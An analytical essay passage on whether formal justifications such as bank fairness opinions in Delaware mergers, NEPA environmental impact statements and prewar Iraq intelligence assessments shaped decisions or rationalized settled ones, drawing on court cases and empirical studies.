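A fairness opinion is a letter from an outside adviser, usually an investment bank, stating that the terms of a deal are fair from a financial point of view. The Delaware Supreme Court said that the law did not require one, and that a company's own managers might be better placed than an outsider to value the company. *Fairness Opinions* (Davidoff, 2006) recounts that lawyers and academics nevertheless concluded that a board selling a company now practically had to have one. *Are fairness opinions fair?* (Kisgen, Qian and Song, 2009) found that 80 percent of companies being bought and 37 percent of acquirers obtained an opinion between 1994 and 2003.

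The ruling gave boards a similar reason to keep careful minutes. Judges reviewing a merger cannot easily tell what the company was worth, but they can see whether the directors received a valuation and how long they discussed it. Meyer and Rowan would expect ceremonial conformity under these conditions.

Bowers and Latham (2004), in *Value of Fairness Opinions in US Mergers and Acquisitions, 1980-2003*, quote a Wall Street Journal article that said the purpose of fairness opinions was "as much bullet-proofing a board's decision as exploring valuations". Their own data suggest that both purposes matter. Acquirers changed their behaviour significantly after the Trans Union ruling, which suggests they were concerned about liability. But their use of opinions also depended on the size of the companies and the volatility of their shares, which would matter to a board that wanted information. The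 results for targets were weaker.

A bank has a good deal of freedom in writing a fairness opinion. Cleveland (2006), in *An Economic and Behavioral Analysis of Investment Bankers When Delivering Fairness Opinions*, explains that a range of prices can be fair, so a fair price need not be the best one available. In one case, a bank that valued a company at $6.50 to $8.50 a share called a price of $7.16 fair.

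Two of the usual valuation methods leave room for judgment. In a comparable-companies analysis, the bank takes the ratio of market value to a measure such as earnings at similar companies and applies it to the target, so the result depends on which companies the bank picks. In a discounted cash flow analysis, the bank forecasts the cash the target will produce and reduces future amounts using a discount rate that reflects risk and delay.

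Suppose a company will produce $100 million in cash next year, and this amount will grow by 3 percent a year indefinitely. Its value is next year's cash divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that is 100 / (0.10 − 0.03), or about $1,430 million. At 11 percent, it is $1,250 million, about an eighth less.

### Whether the valuation follows the price

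Critics suspect that banks start from the negotiated price and choose assumptions that support it. Shaffer, in *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations*, tested this with cash-flow valuations of public companies from 2006 to 2016. Because researchers cannot observe a company's true value, Shaffer examined discount rates, on which finance theory and industry convention give fairly detailed guidance. Shaffer estimated the rate a bank would normally have used for each target, then checked whether banks departed from it in the direction that made the price look better.

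Banks adjusted their valuations modestly toward the agreed price. When the agreed premium over the market price was five percentage points lower, banks raised the discount rate by about 0.1 points on average. This lowered the typical valuation by about 1.5 points, also measured relative to the market price. Full adjustment would have lowered it by five points, so Shaffer describes the shift as about 30 percent of full rationalization.

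The estimate covers only the discount rate. Banks can also adjust their cash forecasts or choice of peer companies, so the total adjustment could be larger. But a bank might raise the rate because it sees a real risk that the benchmark misses, and the buyer might have offered less for the same reason. The published version of the study, *Are Third-Party Fundamental Valuations Relevant in Public Company Takeovers?* (Shaffer, 2024), distinguishes such legitimate disagreements from catering to management and still finds catering.

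Stronger evidence comes from a study of how valuations responded when the risk of being sued rose, which Yost conducted with Claudia Imperatore, Gabriel Pundrich and Rodrigo Verdi and describes in *Litigation Risk and Strategic M&A Valuation*. Shareholders who sue over a merger usually say the price was too low, so a low valuation from the company's own bank helps to defend the deal. Delaware shareholders who oppose a merger can ask a judge to set the value of their shares, a process called appraisal. In 2007 a court ruling made appraisal less risky for investors, and a new law gave them interest on their claims. By 2013 to 2015, nearly one in three Delaware targets faced an appraisal claim.

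The study compared the change in valuations at Delaware companies with the change at companies elsewhere. Subtracting one change from the other should remove the effect of events that hit both groups, such as the financial crisis. Before 2008 the two groups had followed similar trends.

The researchers ranked the median multiple of the bank's chosen peers against the medians of all the peer groups it could have picked from the target's industry. After 2007 this ranking fell by 16.2 percent of the sample mean at Delaware targets, relative to targets elsewhere. The ratio of cash-flow valuations to the deal price fell by 5.2 percent of its mean. Both falls were larger in deals with stronger conflicts of interest, such as those in which managers were buying the company.

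Two Delaware rulings in late 2015 and early 2016 sharply reduced merger litigation, and valuations in fairness opinions there returned to roughly their pre-2008 level. The valuations had now shifted both times the legal use of the opinions changed, which is hard to explain by a gradual change in Delaware companies.

Part of the fall in the cash-flow ratio may have come from boards negotiating higher prices, without banks changing their valuations. Premiums at Delaware targets did rise by about 3 percent after 2007. But higher prices would not explain the change in peers, since that measure does not include the deal price.

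The lower valuations seem to have protected the deals from challenges. Appraisal petitions rose by 7.0 percent among Delaware targets whose banks chose low-valued peers and by 11.4 percent among those whose banks chose high-valued peers. Premiums fell slightly in the low-valued group, so shareholders may have received less for their shares. Delaware had made it easier to challenge a price, which gave boards a reason to obtain valuations that were less useful for judging that price.

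Managers who buy their own company have an especially clear interest in a low valuation. *The Cost of Equity* (Eaton, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 899 deals from 1993 to 2017 and found that banks used discount rates 4.1 to 5.6 percentage points higher in management buyouts than in other deals. In the example above, raising the rate from 15 to 20 percent would reduce the company's value by 29 percent. Companies bought by their managers may be riskier in ways the study could not control for, but the difference in risk would have to be large to explain the higher rates.

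Fees seem to matter less than critics suppose. Many banks receive part of their fee only if the deal goes through, but Eaton and colleagues found no significant evidence that this raised the banks' discount rates. *Do Fairness Opinion Valuations Contain Useful Information?* (Cain and Denis, 2010) likewise found that contingent fees did not affect the accuracy of valuations.

Cain and Denis compared the two sides' banks in mergers between 1998 and 2005. On average, the acquirers' banks valued targets more highly than the targets' own banks did. Each board therefore tended to receive a valuation that suited it, since a high valuation makes the price look like a bargain to the buyer and a low one makes it look generous to the seller. However, *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, a Purdue University dissertation, found that acquirers' banks valued targets well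 above the offer price, while targets' banks were correct on average. This is consistent with the Delaware results if targets' banks lowered their valuations only once lawsuits became more likely.

### Information in a slanted valuation

A valuation can still be informative after a bank adjusts it towards the deal price. Suppose two companies each agree to sell for $50 a share, and their banks privately think one is worth $60 and the other $40. If the banks move their valuations 30 percent of the way towards the price, they report $57 and $43. Shareholders who read both reports will underestimate the difference in value, but they can still tell which company is selling too cheaply. They would learn nothing from the valuations only under full rationalization, where both banks report $50.

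Shaffer looked for this kind of information in two ways. One was to study targets whose deals collapsed unexpectedly, usually because of regulators, after shareholders had seen the valuations. These companies still had their own share prices, so their later performance could be measured, which is usually impossible after a merger. Those with higher valuations later had better returns, even after Shaffer accounted for the premium they had lost. The banks had apparently noticed value that the stock market had missed. However, the sample was small, and companies in deals that regulators oppose may not be typical.

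For completed deals, Shaffer inferred the target's value to its new owner from the acquirer's share performance. Valuations improved predictions of this value beyond what the target's earlier share price could provide, probably because they sometimes included savings expected from the merger. Cain and Denis also found that share prices moved when companies published their fairness opinions, and that the reaction was more favourable when the valuation was higher relative to the offer. This suggests that investors found the opinions informative.

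Whether directors use this information is harder to establish. Kisgen and colleagues found that opinions obtained by targets did not affect how deals turned out, but that acquirers with an opinion paid lower premiums, and lower still if they had several advisers. An opinion may help acquirers bargain, or cautious acquirers may both seek opinions and refuse to overpay. Liu (2015), a dissertation on deals from 1996 to 2011, tried to correct for such differences. It found that opinions benefited shareholders on both sides and concluded that companies buy them for information.

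These studies rely on valuations that companies published with a proposed deal. If a board walks away because its bank privately refuses to call the price fair, no opinion is published and the studies miss the case. The research may therefore understate how often opinions affect decisions.

### Behind the opinion at Southern Peru

*In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, decided by the Delaware Court of Chancery in 2011, concerned a deal between Southern Peru, a copper company listed in New York, and Grupo México, which owned 54 percent of it. In 2004 Grupo México proposed that Southern Peru buy Minera, a private mining company Grupo México owned, for new Southern Peru shares worth about $3.1 billion. Because Grupo México was on both sides of the deal, Southern Peru formed a committee of independent directors to evaluate it. Unlike the Trans Union board,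 which had almost nothing on paper, the committee had eight months, respected lawyers and a series of valuations from Goldman Sachs.

In June, Goldman told the committee that Minera was worth about $1.7 billion on mid-range assumptions. One page showed a $1.4 billion gap between what Southern Peru would "give" and what it would "get". Goldman left that comparison out of all its later presentations. Less than two weeks later, it used the same cash-flow method to value Southern Peru at $2.06 billion, although the company's market value was $3.19 billion. One director testified that the committee was "somewhat comforted" by this. The committee began to judge the deal by the relative value of the two companies, which made the exchange look much closer to even.

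Southern Peru was paying with shares that everyone agreed it could have sold for their market price. If the directors thought those shares were overpriced, they had all the more reason to get full value for them, even though it seems fair to value two mining companies in the same way.

In October the committee approved a deal for shares worth $3.1 billion, about what Grupo México had asked for at the start. By the time the merger closed, the shares were worth $3.75 billion. Chancellor Leo Strine ruled the deal unfair. According to The D&O Diary's *Delaware Chancery Court Enters $1.263 Billion Shareholders' Derivative Suit Award* (2011), he found that the committee had fallen victim to a "controlled mindset". The award later rose to about $1.3 billion, or about $2 billion with interest.

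This case is close to a direct application of the counterfactual test. When the valuation came out far below the price, the committee changed the method and kept the price, so the valuation does not seem to have determined what Southern Peru paid. The directors seem to have assumed that they could only justify Grupo México's deal or reject it, and then worked hard to justify it. Strine did not think they were dishonest, and wrote that this mindset often afflicts people acting in good faith.

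Strine could see the change because the committee's records still included Goldman's early presentation. He had less evidence about the committee's discussions. The defendants had produced most of the later minutes only a few months before trial, and both sides agreed to leave them out. The plaintiff's lawyer admitted that he had not pressed for them because their absence helped his case.

Shaffer found that banks adjusted their discount rates less closely to the deal price in later years, and thinks this was probably a response to Strine's criticism of Goldman. The timing fits, but other things also changed in those years. The finding is consistent with the lower Delaware valuations that Yost describes, because a bank can choose cautious assumptions for all its Delaware clients without adjusting them more closely to each client's deal price.

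### What shareholders can now see

Shareholders often need internal records to decide whether to sue. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) explains that inspection once covered formal documents such as minutes, but that courts gradually extended it to emails and text messages. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) describes companies' objection that the process had come to resemble full litigation. However, Morris James' *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026) notes that access to informal messages was still the exception before Delaware amended the law.

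In March 2025 Delaware restricted shareholders' inspection of company records to a list of formal documents. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records*, the list includes minutes, materials provided to the board or its committees for their decisions, and questionnaires about directors' independence, but not informal email. Shareholders of a company like Southern Peru could still ask for Goldman's June presentation, because the committee received it. At the inspection stage, they would probably not see any email between bankers explaining why the comparison of "give" and "get" disappeared.

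The law has two exceptions. A court can order a company that lacks minutes or certain other formal records to hand over their "functional equivalent". It can also order other specific records if shareholders show a compelling need by clear and convincing evidence. A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* describes a December 2025 case in which the company, Unation, failed to appear in court. The magistrate inferred that its formal records might not exist and ordered it to produce nearly everything the shareholder had asked for, including tax returns in place of audited accounts.

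Shareholders have a harder time when the formal records do exist. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.* (2026), shareholders investigated the $12.3 billion sale of Dayforce, a software company. Before the vote, Dayforce had told them that none of its executives had discussed future jobs with the buyer before signing the agreement. But the day after the sale was announced, its chief executive, David Ossip, posted "This will continue to be fun!!", and news articles quoted him as saying he was not leaving. The board had also held private sessions without keeping separate minutes.

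The magistrate agreed in August 2026 that this was enough to justify an investigation, but refused to order the release of informal messages about Ossip's future role. Although the formal records might not settle when he had agreed to stay, the shareholders had not shown that the messages were necessary to find out. That standard is hard to meet, because minutes are unlikely to record a private conversation between a chief executive and a buyer.

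In March 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court made it slightly easier to justify an investigation. It ruled three to two that courts may, in exceptional circumstances, consider evidence that emerges after a shareholder asks for records (Rosenello and Brown, 2026, *Hindsight Is 20/20?*). The ruling would not have helped the Dayforce shareholders get the messages, since they had already justified their investigation.

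*Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) points out that companies with thorough and consistent board documents can benefit most from the amended law's protections. Some boards may deliberate more carefully because they have to produce these documents. But a board with complete minutes can also keep its emails private, whether or not the minutes give the directors' real reasons. Shareholders can still demand emails through discovery if their lawsuit survives its early stages, but to get that far they need specific facts, most of which they now have to find in documents the board knew they might read.

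## Do environmental impact statements shape public decisions or justify settled ones?

Delaware's courts came to expect a banker's letter from a board selling a company, but no statute required one. In contrast, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they decide on it, and to publish the results. Outsiders can sue if an agency does this badly or too late.

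### What the law requires

An agency must write an environmental impact statement for any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, including projects that it only funds or permits. *NEPA's Trajectory* (Kalen, 2020) lists the required contents, including the project's effects, the harms the agency cannot avoid, and the alternatives. If the agency isn't sure that the effects are significant, it first writes a shorter environmental assessment, then either writes a full statement or issues a finding of no significant impact. For a full statement, the agency publishes a draft, usually takes comments for 45 days, publishes a final version with its responses, and then announces its decision.

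NEPA does not require the agency to reach a particular decision. Kalen describes early courts that thought it imposed some substantive duties, but the Supreme Court rejected this reading. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Court said that the Forest Service could have permitted a planned ski resort even if the entire local mule deer herd would be lost, as long as it had properly studied the loss first.

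The law therefore relies on officials choosing to avoid some harms once they and the public know about them. Under Meyer and Rowan's theory, an agency may instead write the statement to satisfy the courts and then build what it had planned all along.

Courts try to stop agencies from using impact statements to justify settled decisions by requiring a "hard look" at the environmental consequences. The judge checks whether the agency gathered the relevant facts, dealt seriously with the main harms and alternatives, and explained its conclusions, but doesn't decide whether the project is a good idea. The judge overturns the agency's work only if it was arbitrary. The agency must also take the hard look early enough to affect the decision, which was the issue in a dispute over whaling.

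### The Makah whale hunt

The Makah, a tribe in Washington State, have hunted whales for about 1,500 years, and an 1855 treaty protects their right to hunt them. They stopped in the 1920s because commercial whalers had nearly wiped out the gray whale. In 1994 the government took the eastern North Pacific gray whale off the endangered species list, and the tribe wanted to resume hunting. It needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission, and only the U.S. government could ask for one. The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) describes what the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) did next.

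| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | The government agrees to work with the Makah on getting a quota |
| January 1996 | A NOAA official tells colleagues by email that the agencies have agreed to support a quota of five whales |
| March 22, 1996 | NOAA signs an agreement to propose the quota once the tribe has documented its need |
| June 1996 | The government proposes the quota but withdraws it for lack of votes |
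| June 1997 | A lawyer for two animal protection groups complains that nobody has assessed the environmental effects |
| August 22, 1997 | NOAA publishes a draft assessment, 28 days after promising one |
| October 13, 1997 | NOAA and the tribe sign a new agreement |
| October 17, 1997 | NOAA issues the final assessment and finds no significant impact |
| October 18, 1997 | The Commission's annual meeting opens, and members go on to approve a quota |

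Under the Ninth Circuit's precedents, an agency must finish its assessment before it makes an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". Two of the three judges held that NOAA had made such a commitment in March 1996, 17 months before the draft assessment. NOAA could have made its promise to the tribe conditional on the assessment but did not, so a finding of significant impact might have forced it to break its contract. The judges contrasted this with an earlier case in which the Forest Service had made no such commitment, because its schedule was tentative and it remained free to change it.

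NOAA wrote in the assessment that it was deciding whether to support the Makah, although it had promised its support the year before. It also warned that any sign of withdrawing that support would probably cause a difficult controversy with the tribe. The majority thought it highly likely that the commitment had slanted the findings.

The timing test does not require proof of motive, which makes a challenger's task much easier than that of an employee who claims that an employer's reason was a pretext. NEPA allows officials to favour a project from the start. The judges compared the date of a contract with the date of an assessment, and did not have to decide why NOAA wanted to help the tribe or whether anyone had acted dishonestly.

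But the test shows only whether the agency could still have changed course without breaking a commitment, not whether the assessment influenced the decision. An agency passes if it finishes its assessment in time and then ignores it, or if its officials made up their minds years earlier but signed nothing.

Judge Kleinfeld argued in dissent that if judges treat written signs of a preference as evidence of bias, agencies will move them "into the land of winks and nods" and assign the work to people who will reliably reach the answer the agency wants. He would have judged the assessment by its text, and nobody had found an error in its 200 pages. He also denied that the commitment was irreversible, because the Commission might have refused and the 1997 agreement no longer required NOAA to issue the regulations the tribe needed to hunt.

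Kleinfeld thought that impact statements seldom persuade the officials who started a project. He thought they were useful mostly after the agency has settled on a policy, because they give opponents information, may lead to modifications, and let the public check later whether the agency kept its word. A statement can do all of this without having influenced the original decision. He was probably right that the ruling would teach agencies to write less down. But reading only the text, as he proposed, would not reveal a slant in the agency's choice of questions or experts.

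The court ordered NOAA to suspend the agreement and start its environmental review again. In 2001 NOAA again found no significant impact in a new short assessment, and the Ninth Circuit then required a full environmental impact statement. NOAA finished the statement in 2023 and approved a limited hunt in 2024. The second short assessment reached the same conclusion as the first, which suggests either that the first was sound or that the agency was still committed to the hunt.

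### Do statements change projects?

Researchers often study impact statements by comparing the draft with the final version. In *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025) did this for 108 statements spanning 22 years. Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 cases and credited public comments in 69 of them. They also changed their plans for reducing harm in 45 cases and chose a new preferred alternative in 21 of 104, crediting public comments every time.

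These changes are good evidence that agencies don't always treat the draft as final. The explanations are weaker evidence because they are recorded reasons, which may differ from the real ones. An agency that drops an option to save money or avoid a lawsuit may still credit the public, and it is hard to believe that public input was behind every change the sampled agencies made to their plans for reducing harm.

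Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, got a less encouraging result from 27 water and energy projects in California. They used software to sort sentences by subject, such as water, habitat or climate change, and found no substantive shift in emphasis between draft and final statements. However, this method can miss real changes to a project, because an agency that moved a pipeline away from a river might write as much about water as before. It can also pick up new text, such as 50 added pages on habitat, that might not reflect any change to the project. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other.

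Both studies would also miss influence that came before the draft. Suppose an engineer routes a road around a wetland because a route through it would require a long statement and probably attract a lawsuit. The wetland route never appears in the draft, so comparing the draft with the final statement shows no change. Agencies can also add enough protective measures to a project to justify a finding of no significant impact, which leaves no full statement to study.

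Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, explains how such early influence can work. NEPA made the agencies employ environmental specialists. Other staff had reason to listen to these specialists because outsiders could sue over a weak statement, and the outsiders in turn relied on what the specialists published. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) gives the example of a dam-building agency staffed by civil engineers that has to hire fisheries scientists, who are likely to care about fish. Tilcsik saw a similar process at the budgeting agency, where people hired to keep up appearances changed the work. Ulibarri and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Hansen and colleagues, in which the working group formed to prepare the statement influenced the final decisions, but the statement itself had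 little effect on them.

Early influence is hard to prove because we need to know what the agency would have done without NEPA. In *Effect of NEPA on the Corps of Engineers' New Melones Project*, Randolph and Ortolano tried to find out by reconstructing the history of one California dam. Wildlife agencies had asked the Corps to buy more land for habitat, and the planned area grew from 14,000 acres in 1962 to more than 22,000 in 1967. This growth came before NEPA existed, but someone comparing the 1962 plan with the finished design might credit the law with it. Randolph and Ortolano still found evidence linking some later modifications to the impact statement process. Congress had first authorized the dam in 1944, and it was under construction when they wrote.

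The people who write a statement may also want different things from the people who use it. Stern (2010) found that Forest Service staff who did most of the day-to-day NEPA work put more emphasis than their colleagues on reducing harm, satisfying stakeholders and avoiding litigation. The officers who usually made the final decision cared most about efficient implementation and least about reducing harm. This suggests that specialists need some other source of leverage, such as the threat of a lawsuit, though it doesn't show that the officers ignored the statements.

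Even an influential statement can mislead if its forecasts are poor. In the 1980s the political scientist Paul Culhane and his colleagues checked 239 forecasts from 29 statements against what later happened. Fewer than a third were clearly close to the outcome. Few were plainly wrong, but many of the others were consistent with the outcome only because they were vague. An agency that relied on such forecasts could follow the procedure faithfully without protecting the environment, which would be a case of means–ends decoupling.

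The studies suggest that impact statements affect how agencies build projects more often than whether they build them. Early influence is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from case studies.

### Holding an agency to its reasons

A separate, general rule requires courts to judge a federal agency's order on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, so the agency cannot improve its reasons once someone sues. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its shares while it was reorganizing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors. The Commission relied on court precedents about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that the precedents did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order by citing the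 agency's long experience with reorganizations. The Court refused to consider this argument because the Commission had not given that reason when it issued the order.

The Commission then issued essentially the same order, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The *Chenery* rule therefore prevents lawyers from rationalizing a decision after the fact, but officials can still reconsider a decision with the result already in mind. The rule also does not test whether the reason an agency recorded at the time was its actual reason for the decision.

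The Supreme Court examined whether an agency's official reason was its real one in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But internal documents and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question since shortly after taking office in early 2017. His staff had looked for another agency to request it, and two offices had turned them down. The Justice Department sent its request only after Ross spoke to the attorney general.

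Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a majority of five that the stated reason seemed to have been "contrived". The Court also held that Ross had the power to add the question and that the evidence before him could reasonably have supported it. The Voting Rights Act might have been an acceptable justification, but it did not explain the decision. As in *Hicks*, the Court did not determine the real reason. The administration soon dropped the question because it was running out of time to print the forms.

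Such cases are rare. Courts normally look only at the record the agency puts together, and they require a strong showing of bad faith before letting challengers question officials. They also accept that an agency may have unstated reasons alongside the stated one. In the Makah case, the government gave the trial court 172 documents, 17 of them partly blacked out, and the challengers learned of others only through a freedom of information request. They could still win because the contract was in the record.

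### The Utah railway and the retreat from close review

The Supreme Court made impact statements much harder to challenge in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, produced a roughly 600-page statement with about 3,000 pages of supporting material and responses to comments, then approved the line. A federal appeals court cancelled the approval because the Board had not fully analysed the effects of additional drilling in the basin and refining along the Gulf Coast.

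All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that courts must defer substantially to an agency's choices about how much detail to include. He also held that the Board did not have to study projects separate from the railway, even if the railway would foreseeably lead to them.

Justice Sotomayor and two other justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. Railway law did not allow the Board to refuse a line because of the oil it would carry, so the missing analysis could not have affected its decision. This is a sensible limit on ceremonial paperwork, because studying effects an agency cannot act on will not change what it decides.

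Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, went further. He wrote that a court need not cancel an approval because of a flawed statement unless there is reason to think "that the agency might disapprove the project if it added more". This resembles the counterfactual test, but it works in the agency's favour. In the Makah case, NOAA lost because it had committed itself before the assessment could affect its decision. Under Kavanaugh's reasoning, an agency that would have approved a project whatever its study found can argue that the study's flaws were harmless. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which welcomed the ruling, treats this passage as unnecessary to deciding the case, so lower courts may not apply it strictly. But Marotta, Stempel and Raphael, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expect more projects to go ahead even where a court finds an error.

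Agencies also no longer share a common set of NEPA rules, and each now follows its own procedures. From 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations for the whole government. One required agencies to prepare statements early enough to contribute to the decision, and not to use them to "rationalize or justify decisions already made". The Ninth Circuit quoted this rule in the Makah case. The Council withdrew its regulations in April 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The statute still requires a statement to accompany a proposal through the agency's review, and the Makah ruling remains a precedent.

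Waters (2026) reports in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has since changed one of its requirements for environmental analysis, partly because of the Utah ruling. On October 7, 2026, the Supreme Court heard a case about the Air Force's plan to explode expired munitions on Guam. One issue is whether a local nonprofit can sue before the territory's environmental agency has approved the plan. According to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit*, the justices seemed reluctant to rule that the nonprofit must wait. If challengers had to wait for the last approval, the agency proposing a project might already have committed itself by the time they could sue. The Court had not decided the case by early December.

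Congress may restrict review further. A bill introduced on September 30, 2026, would limit impact statements to effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the immediate project (Waters, 2026, *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*). In the memo *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026) argues that the bill's new rules on judicial review would make what is left of NEPA unenforceable. Some Democrats support changing the permitting rules (Farber, 2026, *How Could They??*).

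### Shorter statements or emptier ones?

Kavanaugh argued that intrusive judges had caused agencies to write ever longer statements. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020), as cited by the Washington Legal Foundation, reported that final statements averaged 661 pages and only 7 percent met the 150-page limit. Agencies had good reason to add pages that no decision-maker needed, since a judge might fault them for omissions. Feldman and March described much the same incentive for managers who order more reports than they can read.

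Lawsuits are less common than this suggests. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) found that only one in 450 NEPA decisions was challenged in court. But most of those decisions were small, and an agency planning a pipeline or a railway has much more reason to expect a lawsuit. Greater deference from courts should therefore reduce the need for long defensive statements on the projects that produced most of them. A commentary published by the American College of Environmental Lawyers predicts far fewer full statements, although agencies may still study more than the minimum.

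Judicial deference also makes it easier for agencies to get away with ceremonial statements. If Taylor was right that environmental specialists have influence partly because their agency fears losing in court, an agency with less to fear can overrule them more easily. The Texas Law Review essay *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* points out that officials regularly reduce harms once they know about them, but may not look for those harms unless the law requires it. A court can strike down a decision that ignores a harm disclosed in the statement, but this protection is of little use if the agency never studied the harm.

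The effect of shorter statements probably depends on whether officials have already settled on a plan. Those who have not may learn more from a 150-page statement that they read than from a 3,600-page one that they leave unread. Officials who have already promised the project to someone can now write a thin statement with less risk. Page counts will not show which kind of official produced a statement, especially once AI can draft hundreds of pages cheaply. It would be more useful to know whether agencies still revise their alternatives after the draft as often as they did in Stava and colleagues' sample, and whether they keep hiring fisheries scientists.

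## Was the intelligence on Iraq shaped to fit a decision already made?

NEPA requires an agency to study a project before committing to it, but no similar law governed the decision to invade Iraq. In September and October 2002, the American and British governments published intelligence assessments saying that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. They invaded the following March. In 2005 a presidential commission known as the WMD Commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, reported on how the American agencies had reached these views. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, says that after the invasion investigators found no biological weapons stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones, and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme since 1991.

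The main official reason for the war was therefore false, but a false belief can still lead to a decision. People often confuse whether the intelligence analysts believed their assessments with whether those assessments caused the decision to invade. The analysts could have been sincere even if their assessments had no effect on the decision.

### Which came first?

| Date | Policy | Intelligence |
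|---|---|---|
| May 2002 | White House officials ask for a public paper on Iraq's weapons | Analysts start drafting it without first writing a full classified assessment |
| July 23, 2002 | Tony Blair, the British prime minister, discusses an invasion with his advisers | The head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, reports on talks in Washington |
| August 26, 2002 | Vice President Dick Cheney says there is no doubt that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction | The American agencies have never written a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons |
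| September 9–17, 2002 | Senators debating military action ask for an estimate | Analysts write one in about three weeks |
| September 24, 2002 | Blair publishes a dossier on Iraq's weapons | The dossier uses secret assessments but leaves out some of their warnings |
| October 1–4, 2002 | Congress prepares to vote on the use of force, which it authorizes a week later | The agencies finish the classified estimate, and the CIA's director publishes the public paper |
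| November 27, 2002 | United Nations inspectors return to Iraq | Nuclear inspectors later conclude that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably for rockets |
| February 5, 2003 | Secretary of State Colin Powell presents the case for action to the United Nations | CIA officers doubt the main source on mobile laboratories, but nobody tells Powell |
| March 20, 2003 | The invasion begins | The agencies have not revised the October estimate |

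The minutes of Blair's July meeting became known as the Downing Street memo after a newspaper published them in 2005. In PBS NewsHour's *Text of Downing Street Memo* (2005), the head of MI6 reports that Washington now saw military action as inevitable, and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The foreign secretary thought Bush had made up his mind, and called the case thin because Saddam Hussein was not threatening his neighbours and had less capability than Libya, North Korea or Iran.

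Danner (2005), in *The Secret Way to War*, treats the Downing Street memo as confirmation that Bush had decided on war by July 2002. Others found it vague, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What the 'Downing Street' memos show*. The memo is good evidence of what senior British officials thought, but weaker evidence about Bush, because the MI6 chief was passing on an impression, which an aide then condensed into a few sentences.

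The same minutes suggest that the officials believed the weapons existed. They asked what would happen if Saddam used them on the first day of the war, or against Kuwait or Israel. If they had thought the threat was invented, they would have had no reason to worry about this in a secret meeting.

The order of the American documents is more revealing. The administration asked for a public paper four months before anyone began the classified estimate, which Congress requested. Cheney was already describing Iraq's weapons as a fact before the estimate existed, as the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* points out, so the estimate cannot have been his reason.

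### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

The WMD Commission concluded that the evidence available at the time favoured the view that the tubes were for rockets. They were made of the same alloy, and to exactly the same dimensions, as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They were so badly suited to centrifuges that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to produce material for one bomb a year. The CIA took the high price Iraq had paid, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of a nuclear purpose. But an American manufacturer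 quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 a tube, even without the tight tolerances Iraq wanted.

In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused on the grounds that the tubes were for centrifuges, which was the conclusion the specifications could have helped test.

Both dissents appeared in the classified estimate. In the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the Department of Energy's disagreement is in brackets after the majority view, and the State Department's fills two paragraphs at the end. The public paper named neither department and stated that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges but that "some" thought they were for conventional weapons.

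The word "most" was misleading. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) explains that the majority consisted of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two agencies that mainly collect satellite images and intercepted communications. The four agencies that analysed every kind of evidence had split two to two. The officials responsible said they left out the agencies' names to avoid giving Iraq a believable cover story. That concern is reasonable in general, but Iraq had already told inspectors that it used this alloy in its rockets.

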